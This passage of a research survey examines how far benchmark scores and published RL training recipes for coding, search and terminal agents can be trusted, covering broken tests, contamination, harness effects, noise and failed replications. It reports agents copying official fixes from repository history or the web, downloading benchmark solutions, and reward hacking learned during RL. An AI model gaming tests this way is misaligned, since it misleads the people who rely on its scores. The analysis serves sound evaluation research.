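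A paper that reports an unstable baseline should therefore give the largest and average mismatch, the number formats, the age of the rollouts and whether it used routing replay. Repeating the baseline on a small model with matched software would be better still. Exact matching slows generation, but a small run could show whether the algorithm itself caused the instability.

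## Whether benchmark scores can count as evidence

Most of the evidence about agents in the earlier sections comes from a few public benchmarks, above all SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp. Differences between recipes on these tests are often small. SAO's lead over GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, for example, was 14 tasks out of 500, so a few dozen defective tasks could matter. A score can mislead if the model has seen the answers, the tests are faulty, someone changed the harness, or developers tuned their system on the tasks they report results on.

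### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench takes its tasks from old GitHub issues and grades each patch with the tests that accompanied the original fix. Developers wrote those tests to check their own change, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI therefore had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accept only a particular implementation. For example, one task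 fails any patch without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that isn't described in the issue. One of these tasks is based on a change that fixed three problems, but its description covers only one.

OpenAI picked these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the rest. The research group Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

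The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter that the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the software being fixed, had added that parameter around version 4.1.

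OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points memory adds. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without knowing the fix, no model could score much above 84% by skill alone. But in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 without internet access, and it solved 458 of 492 tasks, or 93%. The model may have guessed what some of the flawed tests required, but memory is an obvious possible explanation for the other flawed tasks it solved.

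OpenAI recommended that developers switch to Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Frontier scores on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the errors can lower or raise a score.

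The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, replacing it with the DeepSWE benchmark raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, although neither model had changed.

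Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired SWE-Bench Pro in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, changing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. They discarded 89 tasks, and for nearly half of the 480 they changed only the grading files. When they rewrote a task's instructions, an engineer who had never seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the remaining 642 tasks (99.4%), so the repaired benchmark can no longer measure progress among the best systems. It still separates weaker systems, which scored as low as 87.2%.

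### Agents that look up the fix

An agent can also find the answer during the test. Someone fixed each of these bugs long ago, so the solution is on GitHub and sometimes in the history of the repository the agent is working in.

For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain at Cursor had a model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. Jain then removed the repositories' history, blocked most internet access and reran the tests. The table includes results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages.

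| Benchmark | Model | Standard set-up | Sealed set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |

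The leaks did not help all models equally. On SWE-bench Multilingual, sealing the environment cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 by more than half, from 14.8 points to 6.0. Composer 2.5, which had been level with GPT-5.4, fell 3.6 points behind. Some of the losses may instead have occurred because the sealed set-up also stopped agents from reading documentation online.

Cursor has its own private benchmark to promote, but others have found the same problem. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han's DeepSeek and Qwen agents retrieved the official fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Their Claude agents did so in only 4 of 445, so the rate varies a lot with the model and set-up.

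Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the official fix on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so it apparently could have solved most of the tasks without copying. The other 114 would have added almost 16 points to its score.

### When an ablation survives contamination

Contamination does less harm to a comparison between two versions of one base model. Suppose both versions know the answers to a share $c$ of the tasks. On the rest, the baseline solves a share $p$ and the new recipe solves $p+d$. The measured difference is

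$$\big[c+(1-c)(p+d)\big]-\big[c+(1-c)p\big]=(1-c)\,d$$

With $c=0.3$, $p=0.40$ and $d=0.05$, the scores are 58% and 61.5% instead of 40% and 45%. The gain measured in the ablation is 3.5 points instead of 5, but the better recipe still scores higher. Tasks that no correct solution can pass shrink the difference in the same way.

This defence fails if training changes how much the model uses the leak. Suppose the baseline recalls the fix on half of the leaked tasks and solves 40% of everything else. If RL raises its recall to 80% without improving its debugging, its score still rises by 5.4 points. RL rewards whatever passes the tests, so this could easily happen. Random rewards had a similar effect on Qwen2.5, whose training data probably included MATH-500.

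An agent may also learn during RL to search for leaks. Cursor reports that training Composer 2.5 on large numbers of synthetic tasks led to unexpected reward hacking. The model's SWE-Bench Pro score fell by 20.7 points in the sealed set-up, the largest drop in Jain's study. Jain does not report the drop for the model before RL, so it's unclear how much of this behaviour came from training.

The defence also fails if only one version has been exposed to the answers. If a team adds a stronger model's rollouts to its fine-tuning data, and the stronger model has memorised fixes or looked them up, the fine-tuned model can learn those fixes from the rollouts. The defence does not apply to comparisons between agents with different base models, which include most comparisons between laboratories' pipelines.

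A team can test for these problems by sealing the environment and splitting the benchmark by whether the base model can recite each task's fix. If scores rise only on the tasks whose fixes it can recite, the gain probably comes from better recall.

### How far a harness change moves a score

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tested the same models in both Terminus-2, a harness that provides only a command line, and OpenAI's own Codex harness. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex, while the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4% and 52.1%. The gap between the two models was 13.1 points in Terminus-2 and 2.6 points in Codex.

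Liu and Han's experiment is better controlled, because they also repeated runs unchanged. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Four of the models also attempted the other 447 tasks. Comparing each pair of harnesses for each model gave twelve comparisons, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of them.

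The exceptions were large and went in opposite directions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. That model often hit the response length limit, and OpenCode doesn't continue responses cut off at the limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Changing the harness doesn't always change how models rank. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents doing AI research, three models kept the same ranking in all three harness settings. In tests by Dan and colleagues, scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than 2 points across three harnesses, but scores for Inkling, a weaker model, varied by 7.5 points.

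A small change within one harness can matter more when context is scarce. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave an agent a context window of 20,480 tokens, then made the harness shorten old tool results and respond when the agent got stuck. The number of tasks the agent solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Hardware can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

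At worst, a training recipe teaches a model one harness rather than the task. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on rollouts from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. *CoTrace* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter terminal agent that improved in the harness that produced its training data but got worse in others.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tried to avoid this by training Qwen3-8B on rollouts from four harnesses. With two different ways of normalising the rewards, RL raised the average SWE-bench Verified score across those harnesses by 0.48 and 0.77 points, far less than the 7.13-point gap between the best and worst harnesses. In a fifth harness, not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. However, training reused a fixed set of rollouts, and the agents solved fewer than 10%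 of the tasks on average even in the best harness. A stronger agent that generated new rollouts during RL might transfer better to new harnesses.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows how much the choice of harness can change the apparent value of a recipe. Composer 2's starting model, Kimi K2.5, scores 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness but 73.0% according to Moonshot. Composer 2 scores 73.7%, so the gain from Cursor's training is either 8.6 or 0.7 points, depending on the baseline. The larger gain comes from comparing both models in the same harness, as an ablation should, but Cursor trained Composer 2 in that harness, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its tools. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is large with either baseline, at 14.4 or 10.9 points. Running both models in both harnesses would separate better coding from familiarity with the tools.

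### Search and terminal benchmarks

Search agents need the web, so an evaluator can't prevent them from finding leaked answers by disconnecting them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such leaks on six medical question sets, mainly using Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent found a page with both the question and its answer. Once it had seen the leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time, however hard the question was. But Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised overall scores by at most 4%, because the agent could answer many of the questions without them.

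That estimate compares questions with and without leaks and assumes they are equally difficult. It also covers only medical questions, so inflation on BrowseComp could be larger or smaller. A correction from Anthropic suggests that leaks have little effect on BrowseComp if the evaluator blocks known sources. A better detector found 11 more improper solutions by Claude Opus 4.6. After Anthropic blocked those leaks and reran the problems, the model still solved 8 of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

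On terminal benchmarks, agents can sometimes pass the final check without doing the task. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models looked for such shortcuts in 1,860 tasks and found them in 409, or 22%. More than half of those tasks came from SETA, the set of terminal tasks used in training to raise Qwen3-8B's score in an experiment described earlier. Such flaws can therefore corrupt the training reward as well as the final score.

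Agents cheat less often when nobody has told them to. For the report on the open model *K2-Horizon* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 500 successful attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 and marked 24 as reward hacking, including four in which the agent downloaded the benchmark's own solutions. Counting those 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. This 3.3-point drop is larger than many of the gains that recipe papers report.

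Agents that cheat don't always pass. *Tmax* found two clear cases of cheating after RL, and both scored 0. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes undeserved passes with no clear evidence of cheating, where the agent did incomplete work and a weak test missed it. Correcting only for deliberate cheating would therefore leave some false passes in the score.

Fixing a benchmark also makes its new scores incomparable with its old ones. When Snorkel AI compared versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher on 2.1. Version 4.0 has since changed the time, processors and memory available for each task. If a recipe paper takes its baseline from an older version, a change in the test could look like a gain from training.

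### Tuning against the test

A benchmark loses value each time developers use it to choose between versions of their system. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points across repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team that tries ten equally good recipes and reports the highest score will overstate that recipe's performance by 2.3 points on average.

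CoTrace's main result is that its 9-billion-parameter agent improved from 78 solved tasks to 90, out of 102. This evidence is weakened because the project used the same 102 tasks to decide which changes to keep. The project also tested the agent on two outside benchmarks that it had not used for those decisions, which is the right way to address this.

Automated searches for a better harness make the problem worse, because they can try many versions. *TransHarness* (2026) warns that such searches can produce gains that disappear on new tasks. It therefore tunes its harness on 300 rollouts from outside the test benchmarks.

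### Private benchmarks

Keeping the tasks secret prevents many of these problems. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Its median task description is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public benchmarks. In one task, a short bug report points to a retry loop and some production logs, but the cause is a fault in the software that compiles the code.

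CursorBench can also show a wider gap between models than public tests do. In Cursor's harness, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 are 11.7 points apart on SWE-bench Multilingual and 27.9 points apart on CursorBench. Cursor's own model, Composer 2, does not come first on CursorBench. It scored 61.3%, a gain of 25.3 points over Kimi K2.5, while GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%.

But outsiders can't check how much of that gain is real. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks and tests were public, but nobody outside Cursor can inspect CursorBench that way. Cursor's engineers supplied the tasks, some from the company's own code, and Cursor chose its base model partly by how well the model predicted that code. Cursor also uses CursorBench throughout training, so the scores can influence which version of the model the company keeps, even though the test is secret.

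An independent organisation could keep the tasks secret and run every model in the same sealed environment. Each year it could retire some tasks and publish them with every model's patches, so that outsiders could find faulty tests and correct the old scores.

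## What outsiders found when they re-measured and re-ran published recipes

Outsiders can check a recipe by re-testing the released model or by training a new one from the published description. Re-testing is much cheaper, and many reported gains on mathematics have turned out smaller when re-tested. Re-training an agent is harder and less common. In one team's log of six attempts, four recipes produced some learning, but the team did not get far enough with any of them to confirm the recipe's published final score.

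### Released models, tested again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues evaluated about twenty released mathematics models with one standard procedure in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (April 2025). They used the same type of GPU and the same evaluation software throughout, tuned the sampling settings for each model, and averaged ten runs on the smallest tests. Many of the models were RL-trained variants of R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1.

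| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before further RL | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

Most of the variants showed no significant improvement over the starting model. These included the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged only DeepScaleR's improvement to be robust across tests. But FastCuRL came close, scoring within a point of DeepScaleR on two of the three tests in the table and 3.3 points lower on the other.

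R1-Distill had already learned to reason from a much stronger model. RL did far more for models without that preparation, so these results don't show that RL fails in general. One RL recipe, Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, though the Qwen team's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero was the only RL-trained model that consistently beat the instruction-tuned version of its base model, scoring 83.9% against 77.1% on the same test.

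### What 30 questions can show

One question in a 30-question AIME set is worth 3.3 points. Suppose a model always solves 6 of them, never solves another 12, and solves each of the remaining 12 a quarter of the time. Its average score is 30%. The number it solves in one run has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{12\times0.25\times0.75}=1.5$$

questions, or 5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 4.8 points for R1-Distill on AIME 2024.

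Two runs of this unchanged model differ by 10 points or more about 24% of the time. So even if training does nothing, a developer who tests once before and once after it has about a 12% chance of seeing a gain of at least 10 points.

Averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation of the score from 5 points to 1.6, and averaging 64 cuts it to 0.6. But more runs can't correct for an unusual set of questions. The model's true average would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points across random sets of 30 questions drawn from a large pool with the same mix of difficulty. Testing both models on the same questions removes some of this variation, but one model may still happen to be better suited to that year's questions.

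The noise also makes some of the re-test's verdicts less clear than they look. STILL-3 gained 6 points on AIME 2024. With ten runs per model, the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, so random variation between runs would rarely produce such a gap. But on AIME 2025 it gained 1.7 points, so the evidence that it is better at mathematics in general remains weak.

Test conditions can change a score as much as training does. One Open-RS model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and using a different sampling temperature changed some scores by up to 15. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME.

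### Baselines that start too low

A gain also looks larger if the developer underestimates the starting model's score. Chandak and colleagues examined seven popular papers on RL for reasoning and compared the scores reported for the starting models with official figures and with Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-tests. In most of the papers, the reported baseline was so low that the real improvement was unclear. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly.

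*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. It reported a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5. The true gain may be larger than 6.5 points, because better test settings might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not re-test the trained models. Resolving this would require testing the original and trained models under the same settings, so they ask researchers to release trained weights and the model's individual answers.

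Software bugs can lower a baseline without anyone noticing. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs behind a series of papers claiming that mixing imitation and RL in a single stage beats ordinary SFT followed by RL. The worse bug was present in the software used for several of those papers' SFT baselines, but not in the software used for their own methods.

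The worse bug had been in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, since September 2024. Training software often splits a batch into small pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. When DeepSpeed kept the optimiser's data in ordinary memory to save space on the GPU, only the first piece's gradients reached the optimiser, so with eight pieces, seven eighths of the batch had no effect.

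The other bug was that the code averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece had 100 tokens and another had 900, each token in the short piece counted nine times as much as one in the long piece.

Fixing both bugs raised the average SFT score on six tests from 48.3% to 54.0%, and nearly all of the gain came from the DeepSpeed fix. With correct SFT, the ordinary two-stage recipe averaged 57.0% on mathematics, compared with 53.2% for the best published alternative. On general science and knowledge tests, one of the alternatives still led by 2.6 points.

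Limozin and colleagues also retrained two of the competing methods, once each. One averaged 46.3%, compared with the reported 50.1%, and the other scored 1.7 to 2.7 points below its published results on all five mathematics tests that had them. Single runs can't show that the original figures were wrong, but the new scores put both methods further behind the corrected baseline. The experiments support doing SFT before RL when good examples are available, although they cover only single-response mathematics.

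### Agents under common conditions

Re-tests of agents are less common. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest. It tested six released 7-billion-parameter search agents on 1,176 questions from ten datasets. Each agent answered every question four times, and the same model judged all the answers. Average scores ranged from 18.8% for ZeroSearch to 66.8% for WebSailor, with Search-R1 at 50.9%.

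The gaps are too large to be due to chance, but they may not be due to the training algorithm either. The three lowest-scoring agents had trained on simulated or static web pages, and the three highest on the live web. Some had also trained for far fewer steps or on easier questions. Wan and colleagues compared these agents with their own, which came first at 71.1%. They had to leave out several others because the developers had not released the weights.

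Some search-agent scores are impossible to check exactly even when the weights are public. *ORBIT* (2026), for example, points to an evaluation on 512 sampled questions whose list was never released.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests DARS, which rewards individual steps according to which parts of a task depend on which others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues retrained competing methods, including GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state.

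Their GiGPO run replicated the original result. After 150 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 86.5% of ALFWorld's household tasks, against 86.7% in the original paper. GiGPO also clearly beat GRPO at both model sizes they tried. But in the RewardFlow experiments described earlier, GiGPO scored only 50.8% with a model of the same size, so knowing the method and model size does little to predict the score.

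The re-runs also show how much a lead can depend on training time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DARS scored 98.6% after 500 training steps, 7.8 points above GiGPO's published score, which came from a model trained for only 150 steps. When GiGPO was also trained for 500 steps, DARS led by 0.5 points. With the smaller model, the lead changed throughout training.

| Training steps, 1.5B model | GiGPO | DARS | Lead |
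|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.7% | 77.9% | 10.2 |
| 150 | 86.5% | 91.6% | 5.1 |
| 200 | 90.2% | 91.0% | 0.8 |
| 300 | 84.6% | 90.1% | 5.5 |
| 400 | 86.3% | 93.4% | 7.1 |
| 500 | 86.9% | 96.9% | 10.0 |

Each column follows a single training run, so nobody can tell how much of the pattern would recur.

Many papers copy baseline scores instead of re-running the baselines. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), *BLPO* (2026) and *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) all do this in their main comparisons. The same GRPO score on ALFWorld, 72.8%, appears in the first two of these papers and in Chen and colleagues' table, so new methods in late 2026 are still compared with one set of training runs from 2025. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) lists several published scores on ALFWorld and WebShop but does not rank them, because they come from different budgets,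 test procedures and task splits.

### How much repeated training runs differ

Testing one trained model many times gives a precise score for that model, but measuring how much the recipe's results vary requires repeating the training, because the task order and sampled rollouts differ between runs.

Agent papers from 2026 differ in whether they repeat training runs. *MLToolBench* (2026), *DAGent* (2026), *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) and *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) each trained with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Each main result in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) comes from one training run, as do most of Chen and colleagues' results. *MileGPO* (2026) averages most of its results over three seeds, but those seeds vary only the testing, not the training. These papers are not a random sample, so they can't show what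 share of the field repeats its runs. But training with three seeds is clearly possible even for fairly large models, since *MLToolBench* did it with a 35-billion-parameter model.

The measured variation is often small. Outcome-only RL in *MLToolBench* scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *DAGent* reported standard deviations below 1.6 points for its own agent. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical RL runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent, whose average scores differed by about 2 points. RL had gained about 5 points over SFT in that paper, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

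Differences of 2 points between recipes are another matter. If scores vary between training runs with standard deviation $s$, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $d$ at the usual 5% threshold needs roughly

$$n=\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each recipe. With $s=1.5$ and $d=2$, that is nine runs of each, or 18 in total. Plesner and colleagues needed about 64 hours of H100 GPU time for each run on short Python problems, so a comparison of this kind would cost about 1,150 GPU-hours even in their simple setting. They ran most of their own settings only once or twice because of the cost.

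Repeated runs sometimes overturn a result. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards. Under one reward, the measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Results varied more between runs than between the two rewards.

Behaviour that the reward does not cover can vary far more between runs than the score does. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used the same GRPO recipe 20 times to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a task of combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had learned before RL to say when its attempt had failed, but RL rewarded only correct answers.

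After training, the runs solved between 34% and 49% of the problems. The share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation 3.9 times that of the solve rate. The solve rates also call for caution, since two runs of the same recipe could differ by 15 points.

Tiny numerical differences were enough to change admission rates substantially. Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and data order fixed and changed only how the software split each batch, which affects rounding. Across six ways of splitting the batches, admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with the same split gave identical results. They also continued one run from step 150 ten times with different random rollouts, and the final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

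Whether a behaviour survives RL seems to depend on how firmly training ties it to a rule. The team taught the model to open some answers with "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, it appeared in 0% to 90% of answers after RL. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

All these tasks involve a single response, and the solve rate was less stable with larger models. But an agent's reward often doesn't depend on the same kind of behaviour, such as whether the agent tells the user that it skipped a test. An outside team could therefore match an agent's benchmark score with an agent that reports its failures quite differently.

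### Six agent recipes, trained again

*Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* is the most useful record of re-training agents with published recipes. This running log covered six attempts by June 2026, all by one team, which mostly used smaller models or less data than the original projects.

| Recipe | Model | What happened | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Qwen2.5-7B | Held-out score rose from about 15.5% to 51% | A third fewer training tasks |
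| *ECHO* | Qwen3-8B | GRPO baseline rose from 25.4% to 30.8%; new method crashed | 70% of the tasks unpublished |
| Coding agent in slime | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B planned | Never trained | No sandbox service or training data |
| Polar | Qwen3.5-4B | Reward kept oscillating; abandoned | Software faults |
| Tau-bench, retail | Qwen3-4B | Rose from 73.9% to 79.1%; paused | About 20 minutes per step |
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B | Steadily rising curve | A bug at the end of each tool call |

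Endless Terminals is the clearest success. It trains an agent with PPO on generated command-line tasks, such as configuring a firewall. The team downloaded 2,492 tasks, dropped 138 whose containers would not build, and set aside 192 for testing. The agent's score rose 35 points, which is far too much to be noise on a test set of that size. The run took 550 steps at 8 to 9 minutes each, or about three days on four GPUs.

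However, the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and the team did not run Terminal-Bench, the harder outside test. The result confirms that the recipe makes an agent better at tasks like those it trained on, but doesn't show that the skill transfers to other kinds of tasks.

A less informative re-run compared GRPO with and without *ECHO*'s extra loss on 60 held-out tasks, with four attempts at each. Plain GRPO improved by 13 successes in 240 attempts. The run with the extra loss led by 3.7 percentage points, or nine attempts, at step 14, the only step where both runs had a score. It crashed at step 23 when the generation server failed. With so small a lead at a single step, the experiment is no evidence either way about the extra loss.

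Polar's failure in the re-run is only weak evidence against it. Polar trains a coding agent inside OpenAI's Codex harness. Its developers used a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,500 tasks, while the team re-running it used a 4-billion-parameter model and 293 tasks. The team also cut the learning rate to a tenth of the original because some gradients were invalid numbers. Agents got stuck without the software detecting it, and memory use grew until the run crashed after about 60 steps.

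On tau-bench, which trains customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. The team called that model through an outside service, and the GPUs that generated the agent's replies were almost idle while waiting for it, so adding GPUs would not have helped. Similarly, running commands took up much of each step in the log's terminal and container recipes.

### A bug that doesn't crash

Search-R1 ran quickly because its only tool is a search index on the same machine. The log shows that the agent learns, but it gives no final score. *RLFactory* (2025), a training framework whose developers also re-ran the method, reports that Qwen3-4B scored 48.6% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It lists a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained the same way at 42.9% in the text but 47.3% in the table, so the newer model's lead is either 5.7 points or 1.3.

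While re-running Search-R1 in slime, an open training framework from Zhipu's researchers, the log's team found a fault that had not stopped training. The agent marks the end of a search query with a closing tag, and the software should then stop generating and run the search, but it did not always do so. The agent could go on to write an invented search result, and the software kept that extra text and trained on it as the agent's own work. The extra text also misaligned tokens with their recorded probabilities.

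The reward can still rise in such a run, so the learning curve doesn't reveal the fault. The team fixed it by adding the closing tags to the list of strings that end generation. The fault is different from the training-inference mismatch described earlier, but it can distort a comparison in the same way.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes similar problems on one or a few GPUs. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500. On SWE-bench, training first collapsed. A series of fixes then made it stable but did not improve the 14-billion-parameter model, and Verma finally turned to distillation.

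Verma adds that published results come from the small fraction of runs that worked. Failed replications are even less likely to be published, so the log's mixed results may be closer to what most small teams experience.

### The minimum a report should release

The log's team concludes that the RL idea itself replicates and that infrastructure is the hard part. That is fair for Endless Terminals, but the other attempts were too short, too small or too incomplete to say whether the published methods work as well as their developers reported. Outsiders could get further if every report on an agent recipe came with the following:

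- the training tasks with containers that build, and the exact list of test tasks, including any random subset;
- the code with fixed software versions, the type of GPU, and every setting that affects generation, including the strings that end a turn;
- the weights before and after RL;
- every test rollout from both models, with its score, so that others can find grading errors and recompute the gain;
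- the score of each training run, from at least three runs of the main recipe and three of its closest baseline, with the same budget and a rule fixed in advance for choosing the checkpoint;
- the runs that failed, and why.

Some companies can't publish their tasks because the tasks come from customers or private code. These companies could still release a small reference run, with a few hundred public tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model and the learning curves from three repeats. An outside team that repeated the run and got a flat curve would know to look for a fault in its own set-up before paying for a larger run.
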